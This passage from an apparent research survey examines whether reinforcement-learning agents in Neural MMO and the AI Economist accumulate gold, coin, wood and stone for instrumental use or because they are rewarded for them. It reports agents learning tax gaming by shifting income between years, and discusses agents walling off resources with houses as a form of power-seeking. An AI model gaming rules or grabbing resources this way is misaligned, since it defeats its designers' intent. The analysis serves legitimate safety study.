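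Liu and colleagues do not say whether learned policies produced these prices. Most entrants used reinforcement learning, but a few submitted hand-written rules, and one of the top entries learned by imitating recorded games. A hand-written rule can raise the price with the item's level in one line of code, and a policy trained by imitation can copy this pricing without any reward for trading.

There is even less evidence on gold. Liu and colleagues plot each entrant's performance as a dot sized by the total gold the entrant obtained. This total doesn't show how much gold was kept, because an agent that earns 50 gold and spends it all has none left. The plot also can't show whether gold improved performance. Strong policies live longer and defeat more computer-run characters, so they would obtain more gold even if they never bought anything.

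To show that agents accumulated gold, the organisers would have needed to track each agent's balance over time and what the agent could have bought at each point. An agent holding 30 gold is probably failing to use its money if a weapon it needs is on sale for 6, but it is behaving much more like a saver if it holds the gold because nothing useful is on sale, then buys a bow as soon as one appears.

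### The rewards behind the score

The competition score did not include gold, but entrants could train their agents on another reward. Winning is rare and distant, so entrants had good reason to use reward shaping.

The organisers trained their own opponents in this way, first rewarding general skills such as attacking, gathering and escaping the fog. The resulting "reckless" agents were good at fighting and at using, buying and selling items. They then trained some of these agents further with an additional reward to produce "ruthless" agents that cooperated better, and others with penalties to produce "coward" agents that avoided stronger rivals. Only three entrants beat teams of these agents in all ten evaluation games. But the agents' gathering is poor evidence that resources had instrumental value, because the organisers had rewarded it directly.

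Liu and colleagues do not report the rewards that the winning entrants used. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Choe, Suárez and colleagues, 2025) includes an account by Mori, an entrant who reused parts of realikun's 2022 reward. Mori lists terms for health, death and progress on tasks, along with adjusted bonuses from the organisers' baseline, but no separate reward for gold. Mori does not say which parts came from realikun, or what else realikun's reward contained. Realikun's policy, the best of 2022, may therefore have learned to value gold only for what it could buy, or it may have been rewarded directly for collecting it.

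The contest provides a different kind of evidence, because a policy that wasted time on useless gold would tend to lose to one that did not, whatever reward each had in training. A strong correlation between trading and winning would suggest that trade was useful in this world, especially if it held among policies of similar fighting ability. Liu and colleagues do not report such a correlation.

### Tasks that change what gold is for

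According to its version notes, Neural MMO 2.0, released in 2023, is a near-complete rewrite of the project. Its main addition is a system for giving agents tasks. Each task is a short piece of code that checks a condition, such as whether an agent has defeated a level 5 character or equipped a level 5 hat. A language model converts the code into a numerical summary, which is given to the agent so that one policy can learn many different tasks.

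In Hoard, a sample task in Neural MMO's guide, a team must accumulate 20 gold, so gold has reward value. If an agent must instead equip a level 5 hat, gold has only instrumental value, because the agent can spend it on the hat or on a weapon to win one. If the agent must stay within five tiles of its teammates, gold helps only by keeping the team alive. A researcher could compare how much gold agents hold under each task while keeping the rest of the world the same.

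Training a single policy on all the tasks could complicate this comparison, because the policy might learn to collect gold in tasks that reward it and keep doing so in tasks that don't, like the key-collecting agent in Thorstad's example. Another complication is that agents learn their task at the start of the game, so they have little reason to save for unknown needs. An agent that learned its task halfway through would have more reason to hold gold.

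The 2023 competition used 1,297 training tasks and 63 harder evaluation tasks, including some about making money on the market. The goal was to complete as many tasks as possible. In the final round, the organisers put nine policies into the same worlds, each controlling 14 agents independently. The top entry completed about four times as many tasks as the baseline, after at most eight hours of training on one graphics card.

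Choe and colleagues also report that policies whose agents lived longer tended to complete more tasks, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings across 86 submissions. This fits the idea that staying alive helps with many different goals, although a better policy would probably do well on both measures anyway.

This report, unlike the 2022 one, includes the leading entrants' own descriptions of their rewards. The table shows the share of tasks each entrant completed in the final round and any extra rewards related to gold, items or trade.

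| Entrant | Tasks completed | Relevant extra rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Takeru (joint winner) | 25.2% | A bonus for game events, including buying, selling and using items |
| Yao Feng (joint winner) | 24.9% | Gains in gold, and average defence |
| Saidinesh | 12.6% | Harvesting items, and giving items or gold to others |
| Mori | 10.6% | Adjusted event and exploration bonuses from the baseline |
| Jimyhzhu | 10.1% | The default rewards |
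| Organisers' baseline | 6.4% | The default rewards |

Both winners therefore rewarded their agents directly for gold or trade. Yao Feng added a reward proportional to the change in an agent's gold, partly to discourage it from buying useless items. If the agent discounts future reward, this also encourages it to hold on to gold, even if the gold never buys anything useful. Suppose the agent gets one point of reward for each coin it gains and loses one for each coin it spends, with a discount factor of 0.99. If it gains 5 gold now and spends it 100 steps later, the gain adds 5 points and the discounted loss subtracts only about 1.8, so the agent comes out 3.2 ahead. If it spends the gold at once, the gain and loss cancel.

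The team Takeru rewarded agents for activity rather than wealth. It found that the baseline's bonus for game events helped agents across many tasks, especially in learning to use gold. It dropped the baseline's other two extra rewards, for restoring health and moving in varied directions, and performance improved significantly. The team reported that agents struggled to make any progress on difficult tasks, such as owning particular items, with the task reward alone.

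Saidinesh similarly lists the baseline agents' inability to use gold on the market as one of their main weaknesses. Gold may therefore have had high value under an optimal policy but low value under the policy these agents followed.

Some entrants also changed what their agents could do with gold. Takeru and Yao Feng stopped their agents from giving gold or items away, because gifts seemed unhelpful when each agent had its own task. Saidinesh instead set a reward of 0.03 for a gift, more than fifty times the bonus for killing an enemy. Two agents could in principle collect this reward by passing the same coin back and forth, although the report does not mention any that did.

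The competition shows that agents can complete many tasks when trained with rewards for gold and trade, and Takeru's tests suggest that such rewards can help. The competition does not show that agents would accumulate gold without these rewards. Choe and colleagues report how many tasks agents completed but not how much gold they held, so we don't know whether even Yao Feng's gold reward led agents to hold more gold.

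### Faster versions

Agents may need much more training to discover trade on their own. An agent that sells scrap by chance gets no benefit until it buys a useful item, equips it and survives a fight because of it. The leading 2023 entries trained for only 15 to 22 million steps, which may have been too few for agents to learn that selling could help them survive. In his 2024 thesis, *Neural MMO*, Suarez says that a sponsor withdrew 90 per cent of the computing support promised for that competition.

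*Meta MMO* (Suárez, Sullivan and kywch, 2024) introduced a collection of smaller games built on Neural MMO, some free-for-all and others between teams. It trains up to three times as fast as Neural MMO 2, enough to run a billion steps on a gaming desktop. The researchers also trained one agent to play several of the games with a single set of weights. Testing whether the same agent stops collecting items in a game where they have no use could help to separate a general habit of gathering from a response to one game's rules.

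Neural MMO 3 keeps the items, equipment and trade of its predecessors, supports hundreds to thousands of agents, and is faster still. *PufferLib 2.0* (Suarez, 2025) includes it in a suite of worlds written in C, each of which simulates more than a million steps per second on a single processor core. The paper reports 2,400 steps per second for Neural MMO 2. In the largest experiment, Neural MMO 3 trained for 640 billion steps in three days and eight hours on six graphics cards. That is nearly 30,000 times as many steps as in the longest of the leading 2023 runs, and simulating them in Neural MMO 2 would take a single core more than eight years.

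Suarez describes the scale of this run but not what the agents bought, sold or kept. If agents failed to trade after so much training, lack of practice would be a much less likely explanation, so a record of agents' gold balances from a run like this would be far more informative than one from 2023.

Neural MMO 3's value as evidence would still depend on the reward. In a guide published alongside PufferAI's *PufferLib 3.0*, Suarez recommends choosing three to five things that matter to performance, guessing how much reward to give for each, and letting an automatic search adjust the amounts. His example from another game rewards agents for gaining experience and capturing towers, and includes a presumably negative reward for dying. This is a sensible way to train strong players, but a similar approach in Neural MMO 3 might reward equipment directly, or reward gathering through the experience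 it brings. Agents might then collect resources for the reward rather than for their later use.

Researchers also have to choose between speed and Neural MMO 2's task system. PufferLib 5.0, the current version, dropped Python and third-party environments because they were more than 100 times slower, according to PufferAI's documentation. Neural MMO 2 is written in Python, so anyone who wants to compare gold under different tasks must either run the older software or rebuild the tasks in a faster environment.

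## How the AI Economist's simulated economy values coin, wood and stone

Coin makes up most of an agent's score in the AI Economist, whereas gold did not count towards the score in the 2022 Neural MMO competition. Zheng, Trott and colleagues built the small economy in *The AI Economist* (2020) to find out which income taxes work best when taxpayers can learn to respond to them. They needed agents that would work for income, so they rewarded agents for having coin. The economy is therefore a poor place to look for coin hoarding that the designers did not reward. Wood and stone are more promising because agents get no reward for holding either.

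A longer version of the work, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), introduced the economy's present name, Gather-Trade-Build. The rules and settings that determine what a resource is worth are the same in both versions.

### From trees to coin

With four agents, the world is a grid of 25 by 25 tiles, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. Water divides the main map into four quadrants with passages between them. One quadrant has wood, one has stone, one has both and one has neither. Each source tile holds at most one unit, which an agent collects by stepping onto the tile. An empty source tile has a 1 per cent chance of producing another unit on each step, so the average wait is 100 steps and one tile supplies only about ten units in an episode.

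An agent with one wood and one stone can build a house where it stands. Building it uses up both materials and earns the agent between 10 and 30 coins, depending on a building skill that stays fixed for the episode. In the 2020 experiments, the four agents earned 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 and 22.2 coins per house. Zheng and colleagues think of this money as coming from a wider economy that the simulation leaves out, but the agents can use it to buy only wood and stone from each other.

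Agents trade through a continuous double auction, which works much like a stock exchange. An agent can offer to buy or sell one unit of wood or stone at a whole-number price from 0 to 10 coins. When a buyer's price matches or exceeds a seller's, the trade goes through at the price of the earlier order. If one agent asks 4 coins for a stone and another then bids 6, the buyer pays 4. Unmatched orders expire after 50 steps. An agent can have at most five open orders for each material and cannot bid more coin than it has.

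Agents start with no coin, so none of them can pay for anything until one has gathered wood and stone and built a house. In Salesforce's tutorial code, which Analytics India Magazine's *Salesforce Launches AI-Economist* reprints, agents instead start with 10 coins and can trade from the first step.

Every action except doing nothing carries a labour penalty: 0.21 for moving, 0.21 for gathering, 0.05 for trading and 2.1 for building. The agents don't have to eat, stay healthy or pay rent, so the only consequence of standing still for 1,000 steps is ending with no coin. An episode has ten tax years, but Zheng and colleagues also ran a "free market" version without tax, where it is simplest to work out what each resource is worth.

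### Coin is the goal itself

An agent's utility, the quantity from which the designers compute its reward, is

u = (C^(1 − η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L,

where C is the coin it holds and L is all the labour it has done so far. The number η controls how quickly extra coin loses its value. If η were 0, every coin would add 1 to utility. Zheng and colleagues set it to 0.23, which makes one more coin worth roughly C^(−0.23). That is about 0.35 for an agent with 100 coins and 0.20 for an agent with 1,000.

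The reward at each step is the change in utility since the step before. An agent that sits on 100 coins and does nothing therefore gets a reward of zero on every step, which might suggest that the designers do not reward it for holding coin. But the sum of the rewards over an episode, without discounting, is

(u₁ − u₀) + (u₂ − u₁) + … + (u₁₀₀₀ − u₉₉₉) = u₁₀₀₀ − u₀.

The intermediate utilities cancel. Zheng and colleagues also add the starting utility u₀ to the objective, which leaves only u₁₀₀₀, the agent's utility at the end. Without discounting, training therefore pushes the agent to finish with as much coin as it can get for a reasonable amount of labour, even though it can't use that coin for anything after step 1,000.

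### Earlier coin counts for more

The actual discount factor is 0.998. As a matter of arithmetic, 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.135, so a gain in utility on the last step counts for about a seventh of the same gain at the start. The terms no longer cancel, but they can still be rearranged. The agent's objective becomes

0.998¹⁰⁰⁰u₁₀₀₀ + 0.002 × (u₀ + 0.998u₁ + 0.998²u₂ + … + 0.998⁹⁹⁹u₉₉₉).

The weights in this expression add up to 1, so the objective is a weighted average of the agent's utility over the whole episode, with 13.5 per cent of the weight on the final step and 86.5 per cent on the earlier ones. Discounting gives the agent credit for holding coin during the episode as well as at the end, without weakening the reward for holding it.

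In the AI Economist, an agent with 100 coins that earns 5 more and wastes them 100 steps later still has a net gain of about 0.31 utility. Yao Feng's reward for gains in gold had the same side effect in the 2023 Neural MMO competition.

Discounting mainly affects timing. Delaying a profitable house by 10 steps reduces an agent's net gain by 2 per cent, and delaying it by 100 steps reduces it by 18 per cent. Discounting has little effect on whether the house is worth building, because it shrinks the labour and the payment at the same rate. A factor of 0.998 also discounts future rewards much less than the 0.95 used in the 2020 version of Neural MMO.

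### What another house is worth

The table shows how much utility an agent gains from the payment for one more house, before subtracting the disutility of labour. The figures are calculated from the utility formula, not measured in an experiment.

| Coins already held | 10-coin house | 22.2-coin house | 30-coin house |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.65 | 14.13 | 17.82 |
| 100 | 3.43 | 7.52 | 10.08 |
| 1,000 | 2.04 | 4.52 | 6.10 |

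The labour of building a house lowers an agent's utility by 2.1. After subtracting this, an agent that earns 10 coins per house gains a lot from its first house, gains much less once it has 100 coins, and loses slightly at 1,000. The most skilled builder still gains about 4 per house at 1,000 coins.

An agent that gathers its own materials must step onto a wood tile and a stone tile, then step off again, because houses cannot stand on source tiles. If each step onto a source tile counts as both moving and gathering, this adds at least 1.05 labour per house, even when everything is side by side, and raises the total from 2.1 to at least 3.15. At 2.1 labour per house, the 10-coin builder would keep gaining until it had about 880 coins, or 88 houses, but at 3.15 it should stop after 15 houses.

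A builder earning 22.2 coins per house, with the same 3.15 units of labor for each, would keep gaining utility until about the 219th house. Each house takes at least four steps, so an episode has time for at most 250. Walking and the slow regrowth of materials would probably limit the agent to far fewer than 219, so the coin from another house would still be worth the labor when the episode ended.

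Zheng and colleagues drew the same pattern in 2020 for a simplified case without trade. Utility rises with each house an agent builds, peaks and then falls, and the peak comes later for more skilled agents. When they had people play the game, the screen showed each player how many profitable houses were left to build.

An agent stops building when the labour for another house would lower its utility more than the coin would raise it, not because it has met a need. Unlike food in Neural MMO, coin has no maximum, and its marginal utility, C^(−0.23), gets smaller but never reaches zero. If labour did not reduce utility, every further coin would raise the agent's utility for as long as the episode lasted.

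This makes it hard to define a surplus of coin, since these agents have no needs that coin could meet. A person with 1,000 coins might be saving for a bad winter or for old age, but an agent in Gather-Trade-Build has neither to save for. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *The AI Economist*, the peer-reviewed version of the work, that the economy leaves out many of the opportunities, costs and decisions that real people face. These omissions matter less for comparing taxes than for studying why an agent saves.

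### Five coins for one wood

Agents can also use coin to make more coin. For example, a builder that earns 22.2 coins per house has 100 coins, one stone and no wood. It buys one wood for 5 coins and builds a house. The table shows the arithmetic, rounded and without discounting.

| Action | Coins | Utility from coin | Labour | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy one wood | 100 → 95 | −1.74 | −0.05 | −1.79 |
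| Build a house | 95 → 117.2 | +7.60 | −2.10 | +5.50 |
| Both together | 100 → 117.2 | +5.85 | −2.15 | +3.70 |

Spending 5 coins on wood brings a negative reward on its own, so an agent that cared only about the next step would never do it. The builder accepts this loss for a larger gain later. With the discount factor of 0.998, the purchase would still be worthwhile if the builder had to wait 500 steps before it could build. At 0.95, it would have to build within about 21 steps.

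An agent that earns only 10 coins per house would lose utility by buying the same wood at the same price. It would end with 105 coins, which adds 1.72 utility, but the labour subtracts 2.15, for a net loss of 0.43. It would do better to sell its stone for 5 coins, for a net gain of 1.67. Trained agents learned to divide the work in roughly this way, with the less skilled ones selling materials to the more skilled.

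So coin has instrumental value as well as reward value, and its instrumental value is largest for an agent that has very little. Suppose an agent that earns 22.2 coins per house has one stone and exactly 5 coins, and can get wood only by buying it. Keeping the 5 coins is worth 4.48 in reward compared with having none. If the agent instead spends them on wood and builds a house, it ends up with 22.2 coins, worth 14.13, minus 2.15 for labour, which leaves 11.98. The extra 7.50 comes from using the coins to buy wood and build.

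An agent soon has all the coin it needs to buy wood and stone. It can have five bids open for each, at no more than 10 coins per bid, so 100 coins would cover every bid it could make at once. A builder that buys at sensible prices also earns its money back with each house, and no project costs anything close to 1,000 coins. Coins beyond the first hundred or so therefore add little or no buying power, and nearly all their value is reward value.

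Even the 7.50 depends on the reward for coin, since a house is useful only for the coins it pays. If a researcher removed coin from the utility function, only the penalty for labour would remain, and the best policy would be to stand still. Radke and colleagues' version of Neural MMO has the same problem with food and water. A useful test would have to give agents some other benefit from coin.

### Wood and stone are worth something until the end

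Wood and stone do not appear in the utility function, so all their value is instrumental. To the builder with 100 coins and one stone, a piece of wood is worth 5.42 in utility: 7.52 from the house payment minus 2.10 for the labour of building. A second piece of wood cannot become a house without a second stone, but the builder can sell it. A sale at 5 coins would add about 1.6 in utility after labour. Without trade, the second piece would be as useless as the second axe in the earlier example.

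How much wood is worth having depends on how much stone the agent has or can get, what other agents will pay for wood and how many steps are left. None of these factors sets a fixed limit on how much is worth having, and the published settings don't limit how much an agent can carry. Wood and stone do not rot, and agents cannot steal them.

But an agent has little reason to keep a large stock. Once it has wood, stone and a place to build, waiting usually only delays the payment. It might hold wood while it looks for stone, or keep a few units in the hope of a better price. Those few units have option value, because the agent would sell them at once if it knew the price would not rise. Both reasons justify only a modest stock that rises and falls.

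At the end of an episode, wood is worth nothing to an agent, while coin is what it was trying to get. This suggests a simple check on whether an agent gathers wood because it is useful or out of habit. As the time left to build or sell runs out, an agent that gathers wood for its use should stop gathering and use up or sell what it has, whereas one that has merely learned to pick up wood on sight would carry on to the last step. Zheng and colleagues list progress through the current tax year among what agents observe, so a researcher running this check should make sure that agents can also tell how much of the whole episode is left.

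The raw data for the 2022 paper is public, in a dataset also titled *The AI Economist* (2021) that covers six layouts of Gather-Trade-Build. Researchers may be able to use it to look for this pattern without training new agents.

The absence of a reward for wood also makes the economy harder to learn. Many actions carry a labour penalty and few bring in coin, so an agent that explores at random can learn to do nothing. Zheng and colleagues therefore started training with a low labour penalty and raised it gradually. For studying acquisition, this is a better solution than the bonuses for items and trade in the 2023 Neural MMO competition. It reduces the penalty for early mistakes without rewarding an agent for picking up wood, so an agent that ends up gathering wood has learned to do so for the coin it brings.

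### Houses as walls

An agent earns coin once for building a house, which then stands for the rest of the episode. The house brings in no rent, and its owner cannot sell it or take it apart for materials. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (Dizaji, 2024) extends the AI Economist so that agents can also trade houses and building skill, which could make a house worth holding for its resale price.

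In the original rules, a house's only other effect is that other agents can't walk through it. Zheng and colleagues point out that agents can hinder each other by blocking their paths, and that an agent cut off from resources will build fewer houses later. Agents move in only four directions, so an agent can keep a source tile in open ground to itself by building four houses around it. One tile supplies only about ten units in an episode, but a few houses across a passage might close off a whole quadrant.

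Blocking a passage with houses is a way of controlling resources that the agents are not directly rewarded for, so it is closer than accumulating coin to the behaviour that AI safety researchers worry about. It resembles the hiders' use of blocks in the hide-and-seek experiment. But each house also earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, so the builder may have put a row of houses in a passage only because it happened to be there when it had the materials. To test whether agents build these walls to control resources, a researcher could check whether they build in passages more often when there is something valuable on the other side, or whether they still build there when those houses earn no coin.

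Shutting out other agents could also hurt the agent that does it. A skilled builder makes more houses if others gather materials for it, but agents that cannot reach the trees have no wood to sell.

### The four questions in Gather-Trade-Build

| Resource | Pays reward itself? | Converts into later reward? | Is more still useful? | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Yes, through utility | Yes, by buying materials | Always as reward, but for buying only up to about 100 | Until the reset, apart from tax |
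| Wood and stone | No | Yes, through houses and sales | Yes, given the other material or a buyer, and enough time | Until the reset |
| House | No, but it brings in coin once | Only by blocking other agents | Depends on where it stands | Until the reset |

Removing the reward for coin would not be enough to make coin suitable for studying accumulation, because it has so few other uses. The economy has nothing expensive to save for and no emergencies in which savings would help, so a designer would also have to add those. Wood and stone already carry no direct reward, and they show that an agent can learn to gather things purely for later use, but agents have little reason to build up a large surplus of either.

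Anyone who wants to change the rules will also have to maintain the software. According to Salesforce's *Foundation + AI Economist* page, its owner archived the code in November 2023, so it is still public but read-only.

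## Work, trade and tax avoidance in the AI Economist

Trained agents in Gather-Trade-Build divided the work by skill. Agents that earned little per house gathered wood and stone and sold them to agents that earned a lot per house, which used them to build. In Zheng and colleagues' example episode with four agents and no tax, one agent became the builder and the other three gathered. The builder did the most labour, but also earned the most coin and ended with the highest utility.

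The agents differ in where they start as well as in skill, though Zheng and colleagues attribute this division entirely to skill. The least skilled agent starts in the quadrant with wood, the next in the one with stone, the third in the one with both, and the most skilled in the empty one. The builder therefore has nothing nearby to gather, which gives it another reason to buy. Elsewhere in the same paper, Zheng and colleagues list access to resources alongside building skill as a main cause of specialisation.

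The gatherers' sales do not show that agents build up a surplus. Zheng and colleagues report how much each agent gathered and traded over the episode, but an agent that sells each piece of wood within ten steps can have the same totals as one that holds fifty pieces until near the end. Even an agent that sells promptly needs some stock, because it can only offer what it has. It can have five open offers for each material, so holding five wood and five stone would be normal for a seller.

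### Training in two phases

The agents first learned to work in a world without tax. This phase lasted 50 million steps according to the text of the 2021 version of the paper, but 25 million according to one of its tables. Zheng and colleagues gradually introduced the labour penalty during this phase so that untrained agents would not learn to do nothing.

The agents paid tax in the second phase, which lasted another billion steps. For the AI-designed taxes, a separate neural network called the planner set the rates and learned to raise a measure of social welfare. High taxes could also have taught agents to stop working, so the researchers initially capped the rates at 10 per cent and lifted the cap over 27 million steps. They also kept the planner's choices close to random at first, so agents would learn to respond to many tax schedules before the planner settled on one.

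### What the tax leaves out

Each episode has ten tax years of 100 steps. At the start of a year, the planner sets a rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end, every agent pays tax on its income, and all the agents share the revenue equally. An agent's coin changes by

−T(z) + (T(z₁) + T(z₂) + … + T(z_N))/N,

where z is its income for the year, T(z) is the tax on that income and N is the number of agents. With four agents, each one gets back a quarter of its own tax.

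Income is the change in an agent's coin since the year began. An agent that starts the year with 1,000 coins and earns nothing pays no tax and receives a quarter of what the others paid. Wood and stone don't count as income until the agent sells them or builds a house with them. Spending 20 coins on materials lowers an agent's income for that year by 20, but the agent gets no refund if its income falls below zero.

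These rules give agents a reason to stockpile materials, even under a flat tax. Suppose the rate is 50 per cent on all income. An agent that builds a 22.2-coin house on the last step of the year pays the tax almost at once. If it waits until the first step of the next year, it can keep the full payment for nearly 100 steps. With the discount factor of 0.998, a tax bill postponed by 100 steps costs the agent about 18 per cent less. If we ignore labour and treat every coin as equally valuable, this would justify holding the materials for up to about 30 steps. A good policy might therefore stockpile wood and stone towards the end of each year except the last, then build several houses at the start of the next.

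Tax brackets can make it worth waiting much longer. Suppose the tax is 60 per cent on income between 39 and 160 coins and zero on everything else. This exaggerates the planner's learned schedule, in which rates were highest in that range and lowest on either side. The table compares three ways for an agent to build 14 houses in two years.

| Plan | Income, year 1 | Income, year 2 | Total tax |
|---|---|---|---|
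| Build seven houses each year | 155.4 | 155.4 | 139.7 |
| Gather for seven houses in year 1, build all 14 in year 2 | 0 | 310.8 | 72.6 |
| Do nothing in year 1, gather for and build all 14 in year 2 | 0 | 310.8 | 72.6 |

An agent that puts all its income in one year saves 67 coins in tax, or about 50 after allowing for its share of the revenue. Delaying seven houses by 100 steps reduces its discounted reward by the equivalent of roughly 28 coins, so the agent still gains overall.

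In the second plan, the agent clearly accumulates resources, carrying seven wood and seven stone into the new year because they will be worth more then, although it gets no reward for holding them. The third plan produces the same income and tax bill without any accumulation. It is harder to carry out because a source tile holds only one unit, so an agent that does nothing for a year loses whatever would have grown back. But an agent that can buy most of its materials might manage it.

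### Shifting income between years

Agents with high incomes learned to move income between years. Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming rather than tax evasion because the agents could not hide income. They measured it by comparing the tax an agent paid over the ten years with what it would have paid by earning the same average income every year. Agents paid less than this under some tax schedules, but not under one modelled on US federal income tax.

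The US result follows from the tax schedule, in which the rate rises with income. Moving income from a poorer year to a richer one never moves it to a lower rate, so uneven earnings can't reduce the total tax. This comparison therefore could not have revealed any tax gaming, however clever the agents were. The agents might instead have learned to even out their income, which is the sensible response to rising rates, but that would not appear as a saving in this comparison.

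The opposite problem arises when rates fall as income rises, as they did in this economy under the Saez tax, a standard formula from economics. Uneven income then lowers the total tax even if the agent didn't plan it, provided it doesn't make a loss in any year. An agent's income might vary because it starts with no coin, nearby trees are bare or another agent has bought up the stone. A tax saving is therefore weak evidence of strategy. A better test would be to take the yearly incomes of agents trained without tax and calculate how much tax their uneven incomes would have saved them under the same schedule. If agents trained with the tax saved more than that, they had probably learned to time their income.

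Agents plausibly learned to time their income to reduce their tax. They can see the current rates, how far the tax year has progressed and the rate on their next coin of income, and they had a billion steps to learn from this information. An agent that has earned 39 coins and faces a high rate on the next one has a good reason to put off building.

It is unclear what the agent does with its materials in the meantime. In the text and figure captions of the 2022 paper, Zheng and colleagues never mention agents carrying wood or stone from one year to the next. They describe the agents as "moving labor" between years, which sounds like working less in one year and more in another. But this could also describe stockpiling, because building accounts for 2.1 of the minimum 3.15 labour per house. An agent that gathers materials in one year and builds in the next delays two-thirds of the labour for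 the house until the second year.

The simulation tracks each agent's wood and stone at every step, so a plot of these stocks over the tax year could settle the question. If the stocks rise before the new year and fall soon after, agents are probably stockpiling to reduce their taxes. If the stocks stay flat while income goes up and down, agents are probably just working less in some years.

### What the welfare results measure

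The project's main result is that the planner found better taxes than the Saez formula. Zheng and colleagues measured welfare in two ways. The utilitarian measure averages the agents' utilities, giving more weight to agents with low incomes. The other measure multiplies equality by productivity, which is the total coin. Equality is 1 if all agents have the same amount of coin and 0 if one agent has all of it.

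| World | Utilitarian gain over Saez tax | Equality × productivity gain |
|---|---|---|
| Four agents | Over 8% | Over 12% |
| Ten agents | Over 2% | Over 8.6% |

These figures come from ten training runs per setting on the map with four connected quadrants. In the earlier 2020 version, Zheng and colleagues reported a 16 per cent gain on the trade-off between equality and productivity. They also tested a learned tax on human players, and it did about as well as the Saez tax on this trade-off.

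The comparison is reasonably fair to the Saez tax. The tax formula comes from a model in which each person decides only once how much to work, and it requires an estimate of how strongly incomes respond to tax. A standard statistical method gave an estimate of about 0.87 in Gather-Trade-Build, but Zheng and colleagues found that the formula worked best with a value of about 3, and they used the best value they found for each setting. In a simple economy that fits the formula's assumptions, the planner and the formula produced almost the same taxes.

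Neither welfare measure, total coin or equality, can show whether agents accumulated materials. Coin enters the economy when an agent builds a house, and trade and tax only move it around. Total coin therefore depends on how many houses agents built and how much they earned for each. Forty pieces of unsold wood would add nothing to it. Equality depends only on how the coin is distributed among agents.

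The taxes changed the value of a gatherer's stock. When the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rose, the most skilled builder bought fewer materials. The price of materials and the number of trades fell, and so did the incomes of the two least skilled agents, although neither earned enough to pay that rate. Wood was worth less because its main buyer had less reason to build. This is probably the best evidence in the AI Economist that a resource's value depends on what other agents have learned to do.

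Agents traded most under the planner's taxes, which suggests that they exchanged plenty of wood but doesn't show how much they kept in stock. Yearly incomes above 510 coins were also 92 per cent less common than under the other systems. If agents were saving up materials to build in a single year, they rarely saved enough to earn a very large income that year.

### An outside criticism of coin

*Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) aimed to have trade emerge with less help from the designer. It points out that the AI Economist rewards agents for carrying coin, which gives them both a currency and a reason to collect it from the start. The paper considers this a reasonable choice for studying taxes, though the reward makes coin a poor choice for studying accumulation.

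### Votes, taxes and wealth

Dizaji has since modified the AI Economist in several ways. These versions change too many rules to count as replications of the tax results, but two of them give agents new things that might be worth saving for.

In the version with tradable houses, Dizaji put six agents in a world with wood, stone and iron. Each house takes two different materials, so there are three types. The agents also vote by ranking the materials, and the government invests tax revenue in making them grow back faster or in extracting more. Tax thus becomes a kind of public saving, although the agents have a say only in what to invest in, not in whether to save.

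Dizaji compares three systems of government. Under the "Full-Libertarian" system, each agent's taxes go to the materials it prefers. Under the "Semi-Libertarian/Utilitarian" system, the government combines agents' votes, and three variants count the votes of all agents, a random half or the richest half. Under the "Full-Utilitarian" system, the planner decides without a vote.

The last variant gives coin a new instrumental value, because only the three richest of the six agents vote on which materials become plentiful. An agent ranked fourth could gain a vote by getting a little more coin. Agents might therefore save coin to gain power, which is much closer to the worry about AI systems than saving it for its direct reward. But the agents still earn that direct reward, and Dizaji does not test whether they held more coin when wealth brought votes. Productivity was highest when every vote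 counted, but total output is weak evidence of whether agents competed to be among the richest three.

### Is a tradable house worth holding?

Three of the six agents are experts, who can build from the start. The other three are novices, who must first buy enough building skill from the experts. Experts can also sell houses to novices. Both kinds of trade give income to both agents and require no labour.

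A finished house now has some instrumental value to an expert, who earns money by building it and can earn more by selling it. The house earns nothing in between, so the expert has no obvious reason to keep it once there is a buyer. The expert might keep a small stock of houses for sale, much as a gatherer keeps wood.

A house is worth even less to a novice after the purchase, because novices can only buy in this market and so can't resell the house when prices rise. A novice receives its income when it buys. A house in this world therefore serves more as a way to collect two payments than as an asset worth holding. It would become more like an asset if its owner could rent it out or later sell it to any other agent.

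Building skill is a better candidate. A novice that buys a unit of skill receives roughly half the income it would get from buying a house (about 5 coins if a house brings 10 on average), but it can later build houses itself and earn more from them. Skill also lasts, and the expert who sells it doesn't lose any.

The published results don't isolate this choice. Dizaji reports how often all six agents built houses compared with how often they traded houses or skill. Building was most common relative to trading under the Semi-Libertarian/Utilitarian system, and within that system, when every vote counted. These figures combine experts, who never need to buy skill, with novices deciding whether to invest in it. Novices also earn something from buying skill even if they never use it, so a researcher would need to remove that payment to see whether they buy it for later use.

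The evidence for differences between the systems is also weak. Dizaji ran each setting once, then pooled pairs of runs in which the planner had different goals, so a single unusual run could easily change the ranking. Dizaji reports training for 5,000 time-steps and acknowledges that this may not be enough for the agents to settle on stable behaviour.

### Learning a shared language

Another variant lets agents invest in communication. *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching* (Dizaji, 2024) adds iron and soil to the original materials and gives each of six agents its own set of letters for naming them. Two agents can build a house together for a large reward if they use the same letters for the materials the house needs. If they don't, the simulation corrects one letter and gives them a small reward.

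Like a useful stock, a shared language takes time to develop, does not wear out and makes later houses possible. But agents in this version rarely tried to build together. Their languages never fully matched, and none of them built a joint house.

Agents did better when Dizaji split them into three teachers and three students. Only the teachers knew which materials to combine, and only the students could build. Their languages came to match completely under all three systems of government, and fastest under the Full-Utilitarian one. Dizaji speculates that agents without a vote had a greater need for another way to coordinate, but calls the results tentative because each setting was again run only once.

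The small rewards make this weak evidence of investment. An agent receives one every time the simulation corrects a letter, so it has a reason to keep trying even if it does not value the houses it could build later. Dizaji plots each agent's materials and coin over sample episodes, which could reveal stockpiling, but does not discuss how long agents kept what they gathered.

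## Eating, sharing and claiming resources in Melting Pot

Melting Pot is a collection of more than fifty games, and what counts as a resource, and whether it has lasting value, differs from one to the next. In Coins, a player scores a point for each coin it picks up but can't spend the coins on anything. In Territory, a player that claims a wall can collect reward from it for the rest of the game.

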